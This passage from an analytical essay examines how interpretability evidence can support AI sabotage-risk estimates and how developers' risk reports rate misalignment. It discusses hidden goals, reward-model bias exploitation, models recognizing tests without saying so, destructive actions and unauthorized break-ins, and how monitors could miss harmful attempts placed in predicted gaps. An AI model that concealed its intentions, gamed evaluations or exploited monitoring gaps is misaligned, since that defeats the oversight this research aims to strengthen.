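or about one in ten million, and 99% of it comes from the unexplained remainder. Over 10 million tasks, this bound allows a 64% chance of at least one act of sabotage. A perfect explanation of the 99.9% would hardly change that. To get the remainder's contribution down to one in a billion, the developer would need an explanation that holds on all but one task in 100,000, or tests that limit the rate in the remainder to one in a million.

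Limiting the rate on unexplained tasks to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests on those tasks. If the developer can't tell which tasks are unexplained, it has to run 30 million random tasks to include enough of them. But by the rule of three, 30 million clean random tasks would limit the overall rate to one in ten million even without an explanation. The explanation therefore saves testing only if the developer can recognize the tasks it doesn't cover. The developer could then test the agent on just those tasks or give them to a person.

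The 99.9% figure needs evidence too. To show with 95% confidence that an explanation fails on at most one task in 1,000, it must be checked on about 3,000 random tasks without a failure. That is feasible if a program can check the tasks, but very slow if a researcher has to study each one by hand.

### How researchers measure the explained share

This calculation requires a share of tasks, but most published measures are shares of something else. The most common is reconstruction error, the share of the variation in a model's activations that a tool fails to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports this error for the readable substitute models used to build Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. The error was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5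 Haiku.

A related measure, loss recovered, shows how much the missing part matters to the model's predictions. Researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and record the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when they delete a layer's output, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. That percentage makes the reconstruction seem better than it is, because the baseline is a model with a layer's output deleted. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 can be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one.

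Errors also build up when researchers replace many layers at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction, which is how well a tool matches activations, from replacement, which is how well the substitute does the whole model's job. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5% but chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

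To study a single prompt, the team adds error nodes, which correct whatever the substitute gets wrong. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, however poor the explanation is, so *Circuit Tracing* scores each graph by how much it relies on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt, with influential nodes counting for more. It defines the replacement score as the share of paths from prompt to output that never pass through an error node.

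For one representative prompt, the scores were 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An older type of substitute scored almost as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Replacement scores are lower because a path doesn't count as explained if it contains even one error node. If 80% of the input at every step is readable, 64% of two-step paths are readable throughout, but only 41% of four-step paths, and the older substitute produces longer paths. A high completeness score does not show that the explanation includes everything capable of causing the harm, which is what a safety engineer would mean by completeness.

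The measures can also rank tools differently. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, the tool with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly worse reconstruction error than another tool, 0.167 compared with 0.162. The 2025 graphs also leave out the computation that determines where the model directs its attention, which they take as given. Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it had copied the letter from the option marked as correct, but not how it had recognized that option.

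A low reconstruction error would not prove that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a substitute model with no error on its training data might compute its answers differently from the original and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. To check for this, they made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

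Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on a quarter of their prompts. This informal figure is the closest published one to a share of tasks, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They say that if they used their methods to look for a problem and found none, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous. If we generously treat the quarter as a detection rate and assume no false alarms, a clean result would lower the developer's estimated chance of a hidden goal from 2% to 1.5%.

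"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" shows why finding nothing is hard to interpret. In about half of the poems studied, the paper reports features for a rhyming word that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned before starting the line. In the other half, Haiku may not have been planning, or it may have planned a word for which the substitute model used to study it had no feature.

### Why an average can hide a rare mechanism

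Suppose a hidden circuit operates on one task in a million, and the readable substitute misses everything the model does on that task. If the substitute's average reconstruction error is 21.7% on all other tasks, including this one raises the average to about 21.70008%, a difference too small to notice. Even if the substitute explained 99.9% of what the model does, the remaining 0.1% could include a thousand such circuits.

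Friedman and Song (2026) produced a small version of this problem in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then examined the edited model with a substitute trained on the original. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts that used the changed fact but hardly moved on prompts about similar facts. Training the substitute further on the edited model's response to general text did not restore the score. If one prompt in a million used the changed fact, the average score would fall by only about 0.0000003.

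A developer could use this kind of drop to recognize tasks that an explanation doesn't cover, but only if someone runs the model on those tasks. The developer would also have to choose the right measure, because the completeness score fell by only about 0.06 on the same prompts.

The unexplained share is also likely to be largest on unusual inputs, where hidden flaws and attacks are most likely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what led to the refusal. If the explanation is worst where harm is most likely, a low failure rate on the explained tasks is a poor guide to the failure rate on the rest.

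Graphs can also omit a mechanism because it is inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and switch off when it recognizes a name. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why those features are off, but the graphs show only active features unless researchers change the default. A graph of an act of sabotage could similarly leave out the safeguard that should have stopped it.

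### What improved in 2026

The biggest change in method was to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces that sum to the original. They trained the decomposition so that each input needs as few pieces as possible and the model still works when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed. During training, a program searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

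This is a much stricter test than deleting everything outside a circuit at once. It is also relevant to backup routes, because pieces that looked unnecessary only while another piece was working should fail the test when the program removes both. The method also covers attention, including computations spread over several attention heads. Because the pieces are parts of the model itself, researchers don't have to assume that a substitute works the same way.

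However, the model has only 67 million weights, about 1/2,600 as many as GPT-3. Bushnaq and colleagues say more work is needed to understand how networks use their weights. The program can't try every combination, so passing the test is not a guarantee. The method also uses ordinary text to learn which pieces matter, so training gives it little incentive to separate out a piece that matters only after a rare trigger.

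Other tools have also improved. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability research, released a public circuit-tracing tool that includes attention. Ladner and Althoff trained a substitute for one layer of GPT-2 to match the model on reworded inputs, which cut the proven limit on the substitute's error by about 90%. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 after rewording, possibly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording.

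None of this closes the gap between what currently released models can do and what researchers understand about them. Barez and colleagues warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, which is a problem if they predict different behaviour on untested inputs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of one network,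 most of them incompatible with one another.

Starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for it gave similar results. The team tried two algorithms for XOR and found both, in 159 places altogether. Interventions could not settle which was right, because each place responded exactly as its algorithm predicted.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which do many things with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

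Not every disagreement between explanations matters. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations can't be unique, because they depend on the level of detail. A description in terms of neurons and one in terms of concepts can both be correct. The explanations of the XOR network conflict at the same level of detail, but Méloux and colleagues note that they may still be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

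For a risk estimate, an explanation has to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fruitfulness, meaning success on data that was not available when the explanation was formed. Suppose that, on one explanation, an agent conceals its actions only through circuit A, and on another it does so through A or B. If A was active every time the agent concealed something in testing, both explanations fit the evidence. But only the second predicts that the agent could conceal its actions when A is off and B is on. A developer would need to test that condition to choose between them, because more tests of the original kind would not help.

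### Circuits that change with the sample

In language models, researchers usually find circuits by running many prompts, scoring each connection by how much it affects the answer, and keeping the connections with the highest scores. A different sample of prompts can give different scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much this changes the circuit. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, each with about a billion weights, on three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned.

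One study used bootstrap resampling, which picks prompts at random and allows repeats, to create 100 datasets from the original, then used each to search the model for a circuit. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits also matched the full model poorly, giving a different answer on 44% of inputs on average.

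Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. For the year task on one version of Llama, the researchers changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for the deleted parts. One combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections, and another produced one with 10. The reported overlap implies that the two circuits shared only three connections. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either.

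A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the test is set up. When the researchers changed only what they substituted for the deleted parts, the circuit's error rose from 19% to 41%. A developer told only that a circuit is "81% faithful" would not know whether another reasonable test would have given 59%.

Part of the variation comes from the model rather than the method. Each connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size, even when the researchers measured it exactly. The fast approximation that most researchers use added more variation.

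Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They tested only one family of methods on simple tasks. Their measure also counts every connection equally, so the circuits might share a stable core while less important connections vary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) supports this possibility by comparing graphs from feature-finding tools trained with different random starting weights. Much of each graph seemed to be lost between tools, but adding back the features that had just missed the cutoff restored most of what was missing.

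If the instability is mostly of this kind, it matters less for a risk estimate than it appears from the overlap figures. A developer could check this by calculating the sabotage rate separately from each of the 100 circuits and reporting the range, as reactor analysts do with uncertain failure rates. If the rates were all similar, the developer could ignore the differences between the circuits. A wide range would mean that the rate from any one circuit depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used.

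Stability would not make up for a circuit that explains little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work on circuits made of readable features. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a model with all its features set to average values. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so even the readable part of the circuit depended on a part nobody had interpreted.

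### Searching for one mechanism

A developer worried about one harmful mechanism may not need to explain the whole model. It can look for that mechanism and ignore the grammar, arithmetic and geography that make up most of what a model computes. Similarly, a metal detector can find a gun without identifying everything else in a bag.

How much of a model a developer must explain depends on the risk estimate it wants to support. To bound the sabotage rate at one in a billion with the tests described above, it needs an explanation that holds on all but one task in 100,000. To lower a 2% chance of a hidden goal to 1%, it needs a search that catches about half of all hidden goals and raises no false alarms. Suppose 80% of hidden goals work through a particular mechanism, and the search finds that mechanism in 65% of the models that have it. The search then catches 52% of hidden goals, and a clean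 result lowers the estimate to 0.97%, even if 99% of the model remains unexplained.

Both the 80% and the 65% require evidence, and a targeted search is informative only if the harm depends on the mechanism being searched for, as a large release of radioactivity depends on melted fuel. Covert sabotage might depend on deception in a similar way, since an agent has to hide what it did. But the agent could do so by staying silent, and nobody has shown that all the ways of hiding something share a mechanism.

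The mechanism must also leave a trace in something researchers examine. The version of Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit the biases of reward models was a favourable case for Lindsey and colleagues. Features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, so researchers could have found them by examining a single conversation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest auditing models by inspecting the features tied to the assistant role. This could reveal a goal that the model always represents, but not one that becomes active only after a trigger.

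Another condition is that the mechanism has no substitute. This condition can easily fail, as the same model shows. The model had an unwanted habit of writing a poem and then adding another poem about it, and suppressing the bias features cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. It also recommended chocolate in recipes, even for soup. The bias features contributed to this habit, but most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features that bypassed them. An auditor who assumed that every trained bias worked through the bias features would have missed the main cause of the chocolate habit.

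Researchers can look for backup paths by disabling parts of a model and by restoring them. Disabling a part that has a backup doesn't change the model's behaviour, but if researchers disable both, restoring one brings the behaviour back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two tests to recover backup paths that a circuit would otherwise omit. The method works only for paths that the test prompts can activate.

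Comparing two versions of a model can also narrow the search. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) explains only how a fine-tuned model differs from the model it started as. If a developer has good reason to trust the original, any new flaw must lie in the difference, which may be much smaller than the whole model. The method would miss a flaw that was already in the original. It can also leave part of the difference unexplained, so researchers need error nodes again when they study the fine-tuned model's own responses.

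Finally, a search for one mechanism covers only one type of failure. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, without any hidden goal being involved. If the developer's agent had the same tendency, even a perfect search for hidden goals would find nothing, and the developer would have to estimate the risk from reckless actions separately and add it to the total.

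## How is interpretability evidence used in release decisions today?

In 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which outlined how it might one day argue that a much more capable model was safe to use. In one sketch, researchers would use interpretability to look for signs of deceptive reasoning inside the model while it worked. If they found none, they would argue that its good behaviour in tests was genuine. The sketch was hypothetical and assumed tools that nobody had yet.

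Since then, Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models will act against its intentions. In these reports, interpretability is one kind of evidence among many, and the conclusion is a word or phrase such as "very low".

### The 2025 pilot and Claude Opus 4.6

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It rated the risk of misaligned actions that could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report made three main claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The first two claims depend on the model's limitations,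 so they get weaker as models improve.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low (METR, 2025). However, it thought Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. It considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited, so the disagreement only slightly reduced METR's confidence. If a model can act on a harmful tendency without writing down any reasoning, interpretability might reveal the tendency when reading the model's written reasoning would not.

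Anthropic's policy required a fuller argument about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says it did not think Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, but that ruling it out had become increasingly difficult and subjective. Anthropic therefore wrote the argument and published it in February 2026 as its *Sabotage Risk Report*.

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous hidden goals has three parts, which match the parts of a Bayes' rule calculation. The first is a prior that models trained in the company's usual way are relatively unlikely to have such goals. The second is a clean result from an alignment assessment that combined simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. The third is an argument about the miss rate, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals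 from the assessment. Numbers for all three, plus a false-alarm rate, would have been enough to calculate the chance of a hidden goal. Anthropic instead judged that no single claim was enough, but that together they made the chance "very low".

Interpretability contributed to each part. For the prior, Anthropic was "further reassured" by limited interpretability work on recent models such as Opus 4.5. Interpretability was also one of four sources for the alignment assessment, and exploratory interpretability was one of seven kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment.

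Some of the other evidence included numbers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score the environments used to train the new model, from 0 to 100, for how likely each was to encourage power-seeking or broad ambitions in the real world. Excluding a small minority where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. These scores aren't probabilities, and to convert them, someone would have to train models in environments with different scores and count how many became power-seeking.

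Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covered all the company's models and several kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic's policy page says that such reports "quantify risk", but this one gives its ratings in words. They are "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. In the discussion of sabotage, Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that greatly increases the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. That number describes severity, and the discussion doesn't give a probability that such sabotage will happen.

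### Two pillars for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used a simpler structure to assess the risk from Claude Mythos Preview. The model can cause harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so Anthropic assessed the two steps separately, covering alignment in the first assessment and monitoring and security in the second. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

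The capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to the argument that a new model will probably be as well behaved as the last one. It again cited the limited interpretability work on recent models as reassurance that they had no hidden goals.

Both pillars of Anthropic's argument use tests of covert capabilities, such as whether the model can keep a secret or reason without writing its reasoning down. They therefore share a source of evidence, although Anthropic describes its sources as "often independent". If these tests underestimate the model, Anthropic will be too confident both that it would have noticed bad intentions and that its monitors would catch an attempt, which is a common-cause failure.

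Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for flaws that would reward cheating. This check caught numerous problems but missed others, and Anthropic says it has not quantified how well the check works. An engineer would need its miss rate to include the check in a fault tree.

Ratings in words also make mistakes harder to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of its Claude Mythos 5 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, from "low" to "very low", which the body already gave. A reader who saw only the summary had no calculation to check the rating against.

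### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 comes closer to a PRA. Its section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. The quantity it assesses is the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic first splits this into three parts:

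$$R=R_{\text{covered}}+R_{\text{other routes}}+R_{\text{engineered}}.$$

The first part is the risk of harm from naturally arising misalignment through one of eight listed pathways. For example, a model might undermine safety research, plant backdoors for later models, copy itself out of the company's control or interfere with government decisions. The second part is the risk of harm from natural misalignment through any other pathway, and the third is the risk of harm from misalignment that someone introduced on purpose. Anthropic argues that the second and third risks are low.

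It then divides the covered risk into three types. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. The rest is unknown, and is either pervasive, if it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, if it appears in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. The risk from each type is a product of three factors:

$$R_i=P(\text{it occurs})\times E(\text{harm}\mid\text{it occurs})\times(\text{share of harm not prevented}).$$

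The table gives the ratings that correspond to Anthropic's claims.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

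In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the formula is correct by definition, but he doubts that it helps if nobody can measure the factors. Verbal ratings are also difficult to multiply. If "low" means 1 in 10, two low factors give 1 in 100, but if it means 1 in 1,000, they give 1 in a million. PRA for AI avoids this problem by giving each likelihood level a numeric range.

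Anthropic's definition of misalignment also makes the estimate hard to check. It covers any computation that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. That understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Hidden scheming therefore counts even if the output looks harmless. This definition is sensible for a safety report, but nobody can currently count all the cases it covers.

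The "very low" rating for pervasive misalignment combines four weaker conclusions. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. For example, assume that the initial chance is 20% and that each line of evidence divides the odds by three. The chance then falls to 0.3% if all four are independent, but only to 7.7% if they all reflect the single observation that nobody has noticed anything wrong.

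The training experiments and the review of the training process don't rely entirely on observing the finished model. But the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment are reassuring only if misalignment would have been visible.

### One premise behind several ratings

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The claim isn't itself a rating of any factor in the formula, but many of the ratings depend on it. If a model could hide its intentions, a clean alignment assessment would be weak evidence that it was aligned, and monitors might miss its attempts to cause harm. The good record of earlier models would also be less reassuring if they had been able to hide their intentions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic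 acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

To see what this does to a product, suppose there is a 10% chance that the premise is wrong. If it is right, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1 in 1,000, and safeguards fail to stop the harm 10% of the time. If it is wrong, the chance is 1 in 10 and safeguards never stop the harm. An assessor who averages each factor separately gets a 1.09% chance of misalignment and a 19% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives 0.21%, but the correct answer is

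$$0.9\times0.001\times0.1+0.1\times0.1\times1\approx1.0\%,$$

which is about five times higher.

About 99% of that risk comes from the case where the premise is wrong. Halving the chance that the premise is wrong would therefore cut the total almost in half, while halving the safeguards' failure rate when the premise is right would hardly change it. Anthropic's ratings seem to allow for some of this dependence. The company calls harm from pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, a weaker claim than it makes for the other two types. Mowshowitz thinks even this is too generous, because nobody is likely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected.

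Most of the evidence for the premise comes from tests in which the models did badly at hiding things. They struggled to reason without writing down the steps, omit relevant facts from their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only at selected moments. But a model that recognized these tests could do badly on purpose, so evidence from the model's internals is especially useful here.

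One such source is NLA, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test in which Opus 4.6 could have used blackmail but declined on ethical grounds. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but NLA's descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA detected more than 5% of the time that the model recognized a test, though in most of them the model almost never said so itself.

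This result weakens behavioural tests as evidence for the risk estimate, because it shows that some safety-relevant thoughts do not appear in written reasoning. It also suggests that an internal tool can detect at least some of these thoughts, so a model that recognized tests would find it harder to hide this. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise sceptical of Anthropic's evidence about covert capabilities, finds the NLA results somewhat reassuring. To quantify that reassurance, researchers would need to know how often NLA misses test recognition when it is present.

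The same premise supports Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring. The company argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause serious harm, that some of these would be visible to monitors, and that the monitors would catch at least one. Mowshowitz describes one monitor that reads a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents. If an agent made ten harmful attempts at random among these actions, the sample would include at least one about 94% of the time.

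A second stage then filters the alarms. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 in testing, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. If it discarded half of the true alarms and the first stage never missed anything, the chance of catching at least one of the ten attempts would fall to about 74%. Other monitors may raise the overall chance. But Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. If an agent made all ten attempts in those gaps, none would trigger an alarm.

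### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out some transcripts of tests with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, among them in August. A wider search of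 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they aren't evidence of strong covert capabilities. But they weaken the assumption that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong, because one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months even though the model made no effort to hide it. A clean record was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed before the incidents.

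The size of the change in rating is unclear because, as Mowshowitz notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A later section of the August report also changes a February rating from "very low" to "low" in hindsight. Mowshowitz argues that "very low" was never consistent with Anthropic's own claims, because the company rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

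He is also unconvinced that the eight pathways cover everything important. Anthropic planned its defences with these pathways in mind, so good defences against them are weak evidence of protection against a route nobody has considered. He compares this to testing a model on its training examples. He cites a hack by OpenAI's models earlier in 2026 as an example of what such a list can miss, since much of the damage, including corruption of the training process, was incidental. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with completeness when it listed the ways a reactor could melt.

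These ratings affect decisions inside the company as well as public releases. Anthropic said in its August report that it did not plan to release Model 2, but staff were already using it. The company now reviews a model's risk before wide internal use, and it introduced Model 2 first in places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, this early review consists mostly of discussions among senior staff, and its evidence comes mainly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. Interpretability findings from those versions are especially prone to becoming outdated, because further training can change the circuits that researchers have studied.

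### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of these reports. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, and METR (2026) reviewed both the February version and a revised draft from March. METR also reviewed a different part of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, but did not propose a different one.

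METR had less information when it reviewed the August section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could not run their own probes or repeat an interpretability experiment. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

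In November, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available on July 15 was low. It also found that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

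METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence because it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it, so other experts might reach a different rating even with access to the data.

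Anthropic's August report also included a review written by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the review included the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment itself. This criticism is useful, but a Claude model may share blind spots with the Claude models it assesses.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also used evidence from their models' reasoning, though not always from the models' internal activity. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. In a sample of conversations typical of ChatGPT, it flagged about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. These frequencies are closer to what a risk estimate needs than a verbal description is, but the monitor can't detect deception that the model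 leaves out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's joint study with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, found that o3 and o4-mini often wrote that they suspected a test. The NLA results for Opus 4.6 suggest that a model can also recognize a test without writing that it has.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro used behavioural tests of stealth and situational awareness, which is how well a model understands its own circumstances. Such tests assume that a model incapable of covert sabotage is safe from that risk whatever its goals are. This argument weakens as models improve, as does Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. Google uses activation probes to look for misuse by Gemini's users instead.

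### What the law requires

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks the makers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. These estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, for example a probability distribution, a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a single word such as "moderate". Anthropic's ratings would therefore be in an acceptable format.

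Under the Code, developers are also expected to decide in advance what risk they will accept. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities. They can add risk estimates to these tiers but don't have to. The developer in the running example could use its limit of a 1% chance of severe sabotage in a year, or a score on a test of hacking ability.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability. Anthropic wrote in its February Risk Report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in risk reports and deals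 with the legal requirements in separate documents. A rating in a risk report may therefore refer to different events from those the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These reports could eventually help test risk estimates against experience, as reactor records did for WASH-1400, though they will be less useful for testing estimates of the risk of covert sabotage.

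Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed the procedures in its framework, but if the framework says only that risk must be "low", there is no numeric limit to check against.

### Numeric risk tolerances

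Company frameworks contain numbers, but few are limits on the probability of harm. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress, which is a measure of capability. To justify continued development, Anthropic argued in February that its risks were low and that its work therefore passed a cost-benefit test for society. It did not state what level of risk would fail that test.

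An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a numeric safety margin: evaluations were supposed to leave enough room for a model to grow sixfold in scale before becoming dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently make such predictions and that it had relied on rough ones. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The current policy instead includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes are not hard commitments.

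OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses two capability levels, High and Critical, to determine which safeguards a model needs. It does not set a maximum probability for severe harm.

xAI came closer to a numeric tolerance in August 2025. Its risk management framework set a limit of less than 1 in 20 on how often a model may answer restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. It also required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can check a model against these limits, which is a real advantage over "low". But they apply to test results, and the framework did not convert them into a chance of harm. At just under the first limit, a million restricted questions could produce almost 50,000 answers,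 and the risk would depend on who received them and what those people could do with the information.

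## Is a probability from partial understanding worth acting on?

Developers may have a good reason to rate risks in words. If researchers understand only part of a model, a probability could look precise while telling us little beyond the opinion of whoever calculated it. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. The harmful event is too rare for anyone to measure its rate by counting.
2. The part of the model that nobody has explained could produce it.
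3. No track record shows how likely the unexplained part is to do so.
4. Any number therefore reflects what the assessor believed beforehand.

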